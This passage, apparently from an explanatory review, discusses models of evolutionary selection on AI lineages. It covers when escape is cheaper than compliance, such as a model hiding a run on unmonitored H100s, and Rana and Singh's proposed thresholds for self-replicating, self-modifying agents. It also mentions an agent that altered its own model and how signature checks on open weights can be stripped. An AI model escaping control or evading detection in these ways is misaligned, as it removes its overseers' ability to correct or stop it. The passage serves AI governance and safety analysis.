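|---|---|---|
| Limiting deployment | Running copies of closed models | Open weights that people have already downloaded |
| Withholding computing resources | Large successors and the total number of running copies | Small variants and small models |
| Denying further training | Variants of closed models, and successors | Variants of open-weight models |

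The cost of escape also differs between the three forms. If it is lower than the cost of helping, the upper limit in the formula is negative and no penalty can make selection favour compliance. This could be true of a small open-weight model that runs on a home computer. For Kimi K3, escape would require finding 32 unmonitored H100s, and for a frontier successor it would require hiding a training run on tens of thousands of chips. A policy that works for successors might therefore fail completely for small variants.

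The model simplifies a great deal. In the part about penalties, there are no shared failures and no rewards, errors are equally likely for both kinds of instance, and display and escape always succeed. The model also starts with a fixed set of types. Fine-tuning and new training runs can introduce new ones, but the equations don't include how often that happens.

Lo and Zhao generally assume that instances in a lineage choose their actions independently. That is doubtful for copies with identical weights, which may react to the same situation in the same way. When Lo and Zhao instead model all of a lineage's instances as acting together, selection favours either full alignment or none, except in an exact tie. They also leave out most of the companies' own decisions. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of c, π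 or the rate of shared failures.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Regulators would need something they can measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to enforce. They propose that developers assess five properties of an AI system:

1. Can it start new instances without a person?
2. Do its prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist and pass to later instances?
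3. Can it vary, for example through fine-tuning, merging or rewriting itself?
4. Do rewards, market success or the ability to evade detection favour some versions over others?
5. Can it act on the world through browsers, cloud accounts, robots or other tools?

Irregular's agent could change its own model and pass the changes on. Assessing only the model's weights on the day of release would not have revealed this risk, because it came from what the agent had permission to do with those weights.

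Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that cover system prompts, memories, adapters and merges, so that inspection extends to changes that compute thresholds don't cover. They would make a system's release conditional on requirements such as shutdown tests and bans on acquiring cloud resources by itself or deploying itself without supervision.

Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds, despite their paper's title. A regulator would still have to decide how much memory may pass between instances, or how many unsupervised changes are too many. They also want agent variants to be "signed and revocable", so that a developer can verify where a variant came from and withdraw it. A company can do that on its own servers, but if the weights are open, anyone can remove the software that checks the signature and keep running the variant.
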